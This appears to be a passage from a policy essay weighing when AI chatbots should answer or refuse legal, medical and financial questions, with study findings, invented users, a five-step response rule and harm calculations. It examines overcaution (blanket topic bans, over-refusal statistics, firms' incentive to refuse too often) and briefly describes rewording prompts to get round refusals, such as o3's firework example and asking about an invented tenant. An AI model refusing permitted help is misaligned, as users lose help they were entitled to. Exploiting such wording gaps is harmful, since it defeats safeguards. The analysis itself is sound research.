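The workshops gathered opinions about good answers but did not study what users do with them. To test users' decisions in medicine, an Oxford-led randomized trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 lay people ten medical scenarios and had some of them use one of three language models. The models did well when tested alone. But people using them were no better than a control group at choosing the right kind of care, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, according to a summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024, later revised). Users and models exchanged incomplete information, and users struggled to apply the models' suggestions.

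The participants were not ill themselves, and newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. But many tests of newer models could not detect that improvement. For example, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) put everything a chatbot needed to judge a case's urgency into one message. Real users may provide much less. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how chatbots advise patients on seeking care, a user writes, "I feel dizzy."

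A current product can misjudge urgency even when given a detailed case. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. Telling every user to go to hospital would eliminate the underestimates, but it would waste patients' time and money and might teach them to ignore the warning. The study's results cast doubt on any refusal rule that relies on the model to recognize an emergency.

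Professionals have trouble using AI advice too. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors, although the model performed strongly alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with help from a model that cited its sources, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led to false reliance. The FDA's review condition may therefore reduce misplaced trust without eliminating it.

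Lay people have even less basis for judging an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated ChatGPT's, Gemini's and Claude's answers to patients' questions. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the lay people rated all three favourably. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier finding that people were about as willing to follow GPT-3's doubtful answers as a doctor's.

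Other users' opinions are a poor substitute for checking. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found almost no correlation between factual accuracy and the number of conversations or reviews among the 1,000 most used customized medical chatbots in OpenAI's store. Cara would therefore learn very little from a chatbot's popularity about whether to trust it.

There is less evidence about money and law. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested advice about donating money. Participants found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice. This result may not apply to Ana, because a donation has no correct answer and she may be looking for help with a decision she doesn't understand. Escher and colleagues report that there is no empirical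 evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal advice.

Despite these findings, users can check some statements. Ben can compare a hearing date with his summons in seconds, and Ana can repeat a fee calculation. It therefore makes more sense to judge whether a statement can be checked than whether a user is capable of checking. A chatbot can make checking easier by quoting the rule it applied or showing its arithmetic. Omissions remain a problem, because Ben won't learn about an exception in another law by reading the five-day notice rule.

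### People with no professional to ask

A refusal is safer if the user will then get better help, but many people won't. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the number of non-prisoner federal civil cases with at least one self-represented party rose 62% between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years, while the number in which every party had a lawyer fell 3%. By 2025, about one in six such cases in the 89 court districts it studied, or 41,377, had a self-represented party.

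A rise in filings is weak evidence that chatbots have met a need for legal help. Some of these filers may not have wanted a lawyer, or may have been able to afford one. AI may have encouraged some of them to file cases they would otherwise have dropped. *The New Pro Se* (2026) also raises the possibility that AI helps people write court papers without helping them obtain a remedy.

*CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organization, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health care provider. If a chatbot refuses to answer them, they might make an appointment or get no help at all.

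An invented example shows why it matters what users would do if a chatbot refused to answer. Suppose a chatbot gives tenants the right deadline 90% of the time, and half of them would work it out correctly on their own. Of 100 tenants, 10 would get the wrong date if the chatbot answered and 50 if it refused. But if the refusal made them all phone a lawyer who is right 99% of the time, only one would get the wrong date. Answering is better in the first case and refusing is better in the second, even though the question, the stakes and the chatbot's accuracy are the same.

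A chatbot should not always answer a question just because the user has no other help. Escher and colleagues note that some people who relied on unverified immigration advice from nonlawyers were deported or faced criminal liability for filing false claims. These people may have been better off filing nothing. If a chatbot cannot reliably tell whether someone qualifies for immigration relief, it should explain the application form without encouraging them to submit it.

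### Objections, and how the legal tests compare

Any rule for refusing will block some harmless answers and allow some dangerous ones. The table gives examples of both for the four tests and for the harm-based approach:

| Basis for refusing | Harmless answer it could block | Dangerous answer it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | A fee calculation using Ana's figures | A standard ibuprofen dose for Cara, who takes warfarin |
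| Reliance | An accurate court address that Ben will use tomorrow | A wrong deadline for a user who seems merely curious |
| Compensation | An explanation of bonds for a subscriber | A free schedule for stopping a drug |
| Regularity | An explanation of eviction from a chatbot that gives many | A single bad recommendation about Ana's savings |
| Risk of harm | A safe answer about a danger that the model overestimates | Advice based on a message that leaves out a vital fact |

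The harm-based approach leads to mistakes because it depends on predicting uncertain harm. In the study of ChatGPT health conversations, many that had seemed safe looked risky in light of the user's history, and a model can't ask every user about every possible danger. The compensation test is easier to apply, but Cara's fee doesn't affect how dangerous her tablets are.

People can also disagree about how much risk is too much. The FDA's examples treat a prediction about the next 24 hours as too urgent to escape oversight, but exempt some predictions about the next 90 days. A prediction about next week falls in between. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that some critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had added conditions without a clear basis in the statute. An AI company that set its own threshold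 would also have a financial reason to refuse too often, because someone harmed by an answer may sue, while someone harmed by a refusal probably has no claim.

A company that looked only at how severe the harm might be could end up banning whole topics, because almost any question about eviction can involve the loss of a home and almost any question about a drug can involve an injury. Asking the other four questions helps prevent this. Contesting an eviction may be a serious matter, but Ben can check much of an explanation of how to do it, and without that explanation he may do nothing.

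Users would find such a rule hard to predict. Two neighbours could ask about the same eviction notice and get different responses because one mentioned a hearing tomorrow. The four tests are not very predictable either, as the courts' disagreement over calculating deadlines shows. But users can at least tell when they are asking about their own case, whereas they may not know which fact makes their question dangerous.

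A company could reduce this uncertainty by publishing pairs of examples, as the FDA does. One pair could show how its model answers a question about a missed tablet when the user feels well and when the user has chest pain. Most users would never read them, but reviewers could use them to check whether the model responds to the danger or only to the drug's name.

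## A refusal rule built from the tests

An AI company could try to turn the legal tests into a refusal rule by making four claims:

1. Refusals should track what makes advice dangerous.
2. The legal tests identify dangerous advice.
3. A model can observe the facts on which the tests depend.
4. When an answer would meet the tests, the model should withhold it.

If all four claims were true, a model could refuse whenever an answer met the tests. Each is partly right, but the claim about withholding is the weakest.

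### Examining the argument

If refusals should track danger, that is a reason not to ban whole topics, since most questions about eviction or blood pressure are harmless. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has a guideline headed "No topic is off limits", under which the model should not avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. Its examples concern history and sex, but the reasoning also applies to law and medicine. Withholding an answer can be dangerous too, so a refusal rule should compare that danger with the danger of answering.

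The legal tests identify dangerous advice only indirectly, because none of them measures whether the advice is right. Licensing laws can work without such a measure because professionals must pass exams before they start practising. An AI company can measure accuracy directly by putting thousands of tenancy questions to its model, having lawyers mark the answers, and finding which kinds the model gets wrong.

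A model can usually determine from the user's question and its own draft whether an answer judges one person's case. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, how the user will use the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model. Reliance depends on those facts. Users' accounts may also be unreliable, and the legal experts Cheong and colleagues consulted stressed that lawyers question a client's account before advising on it.

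A model can ask questions too, but users take a risk by answering. The same experts warned that chatbot conversations lack the confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer, so an opponent might obtain them with a court order. A model should therefore ask only for facts that could change its answer.

The claim about withholding is wrong about how the law treats advice. When a lawyer, doctor or financial adviser advises a client, the law mostly imposes duties of competence, loyalty and accountability. The lawyer in *Togstad* was liable because his advice was careless, not because he gave it. A refusal protects the user from careless advice, but the user still goes without a careful answer.

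A defender of refusals could reply that a chatbot has no licence, so it is more like Marilyn Brumbaugh, the Florida typist, than like a lawyer. Florida did bar Brumbaugh from answering her customers' legal questions. This is the best argument for refusing, and some states' laws may still require refusal. But a company that chooses to refuse for this reason is assuming that people who get no answer from a typist will get one from a lawyer. Many tenants never speak to a lawyer, and Florida later relaxed its rule.

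A licence is also mainly a way to secure competence, loyalty and accountability, and a company can provide some of these without one. It can stop its model from giving the kinds of answer that fail accuracy tests and refuse payments that depend on what the model recommends. Accountability is harder, because companies usually disclaim responsibility and no disciplinary board can suspend a model. Until companies accept claims for their models' errors, users will bear losses that a lawyer's clients might recover. That justifies extra caution about errors that nobody can repair, but it is a poor reason to withhold a comparison of fees.

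### Who can apply each test

Some of the tests are useless to a model answering one question but useful to the people who design and sell the product.

| Test | The model, answering one question | The operator, designing a product | The company, setting incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Notice when an answer judges the user's own case | Decide which facts to collect | Test whether the model uses those facts correctly |
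| Reliance | Look for signs that the user is about to act | Avoid promises the product can't keep | Study what users do after an answer or a refusal |
| Compensation | Nothing to decide | Turn down commissions | Ban payments tied to recommendations |
| Regularity | Nothing to decide | Pay for professional review if the product specializes in advice | Measure accuracy on common questions |
| Holding out | Never claim a licence | Keep professional titles out of the product and its advertising | Enforce the ban on operators |

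Regularity is a poor reason for a model to refuse Ben, but it gives the company thousands of similar answers to check. An error that recurs in 8% of eviction cases is a fault the company can correct, while a single wrong answer may be bad luck.

### Five responses in order

The candidate rule has five steps, which the model follows in order until it has chosen a response. If it refuses part of an answer at the first step, it continues with the rest.

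1. If part of the answer would probably leave the user worse off than no answer, refuse that part and say what is missing and why.
2. If the answer depends on a fact the user could easily supply, and the model cannot simply cover each possibility, ask for the fact. Meanwhile, explain whatever is true either way.
3. If the answer would judge the user's own case, and a mistake could do serious harm before the user noticed it, answer and refer. Start with the safest next step, and name someone who can confirm the rest in time.
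4. If the answer would judge the user's own case in any other way, or describe what people usually do, answer with conditions. State the assumptions and what would change the conclusion.
5. Otherwise, answer.

Personalization still matters under this rule, but it leads to conditions and referrals instead of refusals. Visible reliance also matters, because a user who plans to act this afternoon has less time to notice a mistake. The model must consider what the user has already disclosed. If Cara has mentioned that she takes warfarin, her question about headache tablets is about her own case even if she asks what "people" take.

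A model cannot reliably judge during a conversation whether its answer would be worse than none, so the company should identify in advance the kinds of answer that would be. One example is a dated schedule for coming off anti-seizure medicine. The model would refuse to write the schedule, but would still warn against stopping too quickly and tell the user what it had left out. OpenAI's 2025 Spec treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying.

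When a choice depends on what the user wants, the model should compare the options without choosing one. Similarly, under OpenAI's October 2026 Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model may raise "overlooked consequences" but should not treat a prediction of what the user might decide as the user's decision.

### The twelve questions compared

The table compares the candidate rule with three simpler ones. Under the topic-level ban, the AI refuses every question about money, law or medicine. Under the personalization-only rule, it refuses to give any answer that applies to the user's own case. Under the harm-only rule, it refuses when a wrong answer could do serious harm before the user could discover the mistake. The recommendation questions come with the same facts as the comparison questions.

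| Question | Topic-level ban | Personalization only | Harm only | Candidate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: general explanation | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Ana: usual practice | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer with conditions |
| Ana: comparison | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer with conditions |
| Ana: recommendation | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Ask when she will need the money |
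| Ben: general explanation | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Ask which state he lives in |
| Ben: usual practice | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer with conditions |
| Ben: comparison | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer and refer |
| Ben: recommendation | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer and refer |
| Cara: general explanation | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Cara: usual practice | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer with conditions |
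| Cara: comparison | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer and refer |
| Cara: recommendation | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer and refer, but refuse to set a new dose |

The model withholds the general explanations only under the topic-level ban. Under the candidate rule, it asks Ben for his state because deadlines differ by state, and he could lose his home if he relied on the wrong one. It can explain what a summons is and why he mustn't ignore it without waiting for his reply.

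The candidate rule adds conditions to answers about usual practice because the usual choice may be a bad one. If tenants often ignore a summons, as most people sued over debts in New York do, accurately telling Ben so could encourage him to ignore his, unless the answer also explained the consequences. Ana should know that people who leave their savings in an old plan may just not have got round to moving them. Of these three questions, the harm-only rule refuses only Cara's, because some people skip tablets and she might copy them within hours. Adding a warning to the answer deals with that danger without refusing her.

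Under the personalization-only rule, the model refuses Ana's comparison because it uses her age and savings. The harm-only rule allows the comparison because she can check the fees and penalties before she signs. The candidate rule also allows it, and the answer can cover both the case where she needs some of the money before she is 59½ and the case where she doesn't. A single recommendation has to assume one of these cases, so the model asks her first. Once she replies, it can say which option fits the needs she described.

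Under all three simpler rules, the model refuses Ben's requests for a comparison and a recommendation. The personalization-only rule requires refusal because the answers would apply the law to his summons, and the harm-only rule requires it because he could lose his home within days. Under the candidate rule, the model tells him to respond or appear by the date on the summons, because that keeps both contesting and negotiating open. It then tells him that the notice looks defective, explains what might change that conclusion, and gives him the number of a legal aid office.

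Cara gets the same refusals, because the answers concern her own treatment and a mistake could hurt her the same night. Under the candidate rule, the model tells her to phone a pharmacist before her next dose, and to get urgent help if she has fainted or has chest pain. The model refuses to set a new dose because it has no blood-pressure readings and she can reach someone who can get them.

The comparison is a little unfair to the harm-only rule, which allows only answering or refusing. If it allowed all five responses and included the harm of silence, it would give the same response as the candidate rule on most of the twelve questions. The candidate rule's conditions and referrals come partly from the personalization test, but its reasons for refusing are based on harm.

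### An invented numerical example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 tenants upload a summons and ask whether they have a defence. Of these, 400 do and 600 do not. The chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, so if it answers, 40 tenants miss a real defence and 60 believe in one that doesn't exist. Missing a real defence counts as one unit of harm. False hope counts as half a unit, because it may lead a tenant to reject a reasonable offer of more time to move. Answering therefore causes 40 + 30 = 70 units of harm.

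If the chatbot refuses, 30% of the tenants reach a lawyer in time, and the lawyers make no mistakes. That leaves 280 tenants with a defence and no help. Half of them miss their defence, so refusing causes 140 units of harm. The calculation assumes that no tenant gets false hope without the chatbot, which favours refusing.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Harm if it answers | Harm if it refuses | Better response |
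|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 140 | Answer |
| False hope counts as a full unit | 100 | 140 | Answer |
| The chatbot is wrong 30% of the time | 210 | 140 | Refuse |
| 80% of refused tenants reach a lawyer | 70 | 40 | Refuse |
| Only 10% of tenants without help miss their defence | 70 | 28 | Refuse |

If only the error rate changes, refusing becomes better once the chatbot is wrong more than 20% of the time. If only access to lawyers changes, refusing becomes better once more than 65% of refused tenants reach one.

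A referral can change the result again, because a lawyer can correct the chatbot's mistake. Suppose 80% of tenants would reach a lawyer after a refusal, but only 60% would after an answer with a referral, because some feel they already know enough. Answering and referring would then cause 28 units of harm, compared with 40 for refusing. It would cause more harm than refusing only if fewer than 43% of tenants reached a lawyer after the answer. A company therefore needs to know how often its model is wrong and what people do after each kind of response. It can measure errors before release, but it would have to follow up with users to learn what they did.

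### Training a model to follow the rule

OpenAI has already trained models to choose between more than two responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method it used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed calculations when a prompt asked for the current and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away. It refused a prompt that asked for the same information but began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Ben exploits a similar weakness when he asks about an invented tenant.

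The newer training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers that follow a written safety policy. It chooses between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only high-level guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, the model writes its own answers, and automatic graders score each one from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and for safety, or compliance with the policy (*s*). The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, so an answer must score well on both to get a high reward. An answer can also score for helpfulness indirectly, by explaining a refusal or offering a useful alternative.

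With invented scores, three replies to Ben might compare like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with legal questions." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| "You'll win, so reject any offer." | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| A comparison with its assumptions and a legal aid number | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on prompts with an unclear purpose, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by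 over one point on a four-point scale.

Human reviewers compared the two smaller versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. Mistakes also became less serious. On a set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers risked moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

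These are good results, but the prompts concerned wrongdoing, sexual content, hate speech and private data, not professional advice. The method would need at least two changes for Ana, Ben and Cara. First, the intermediate response should include the details a user needs and state how certain each one is, because vagueness can make an answer about a court deadline more dangerous, even though it makes an answer about explosives safer. Second, the safety score should fall when an answer leaves out something vital. If the policy covers only what an answer contains, a list of painkillers that fails to warn Cara about warfarin could get full marks for safety. The grader would need to see what she had disclosed earlier to notice the omission.

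Later research has focused on improving refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which covers subjects such as violence and weapons, gives its responses a fixed order: a clear but supportive refusal, a brief calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help, and a short supportive closing. That structure would suit the rare cases in which the candidate rule refuses most of an answer. A frightened patient who asks for a tapering schedule, for example, needs to know what to do that night and whom to phone.

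Other studies give reasons not to count every polite redirection as help. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, counts a safe completion as a refusal if it redirects the conversation without engaging with the request as the context would lead someone to expect. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to give harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person seeking help. The candidate rule needs the same distinction, so that refusing to set Cara's dose does not end the conversation about her dizziness.

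### Testing and inconsistent classification

A company could test the rule with pairs of questions. Some pairs would differ only in wording, such as "my landlord" and "a tenant's landlord", and the model should give much the same information for both. Other pairs would differ in one important fact, such as whether Cara takes warfarin, and the answer should change. The company should also count the unnecessary questions the model asks, because a model could avoid difficult answers by asking for one more fact each time.

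Models are already inconsistent about advice. Li and colleagues studied harmful requests and found that models failed to comply with 95% of those about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialized advice. The 47% could mean that the requests varied in danger, that models drew the line in different places, or that each model was erratic. Across all subjects, compliance ranged from 8% for one model to 38% for another. About 23% of the refusals gave no reason, and 70% gave an ethical one. Neither kind of refusal would help Ben, who has done nothing unethical and needs to know what the answer leaves out.

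Human reviewers won't always agree either, but they could be given a smaller task. Law students learn to identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the first two steps count as information, while the last two can amount to opinion. Reviewers could label each sentence this way and check that every sentence applying a rule to Ben's facts states its assumptions. They would probably agree on that more often than on whether a whole answer was "advice".

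Some disagreements between reviewers also matter less when the model has five possible responses. If one reviewer wants conditions and another wants a referral, the model can include both by adding a sentence. A disagreement about refusing matters more, because a refusal leaves the user with nothing. A company could therefore require most reviewers to agree before it trains its model to refuse a kind of question.

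### Different laws and professional review

An answer that follows the candidate rule may still be unlawful. Ana's comparison could count as personal advice in Australia, and Ben's could count as legal advice in Illinois. A company that applied the strictest law everywhere would withhold comparisons from people in places that allow them. A company would do better to keep one general rule and add local restrictions where a lawyer has identified a conflict. The model should not have to interpret fifty definitions of legal practice during a conversation.

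Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI can vary some rules through instructions that operators and users cannot override. It also promises to be more open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including those made because of local laws. For Ben, that should mean a message such as "Because of the law where you live, I can explain the notice rules but can't apply them to your summons." He would then know that the model stopped there because of the law and not because his case was weak. Some users might lie about where they live, but a tenant in Illinois who claims to live in Texas risks getting the Texas deadline.

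Products with professional review need a different version of the rule. One of the legal experts in the workshops thought tools for lawyers probably carry less risk of misuse, because the lawyer bears the ultimate liability. If a clinic has a nurse approve every reply before Cara sees it, the model should name the most likely cause of her dizziness, suggest a next step, and state what is uncertain at the top of the draft. If it withheld its conclusion, the nurse would have less to check. But if the clinic reviews only a sample of replies after sending them, Cara isn't protected by a nurse's check, and the ordinary rule should apply.

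A nurse with hundreds of drafts to approve may also stop reading them carefully. The clinic can test this by planting mistakes in a safe trial. If nurses approve 20 of 100 planted mistakes, the model should keep treating its answers as if Cara might act on them unchecked. A minimum rate for catching planted mistakes would also help define the "appropriate involvement" of a professional that OpenAI's usage policy requires.
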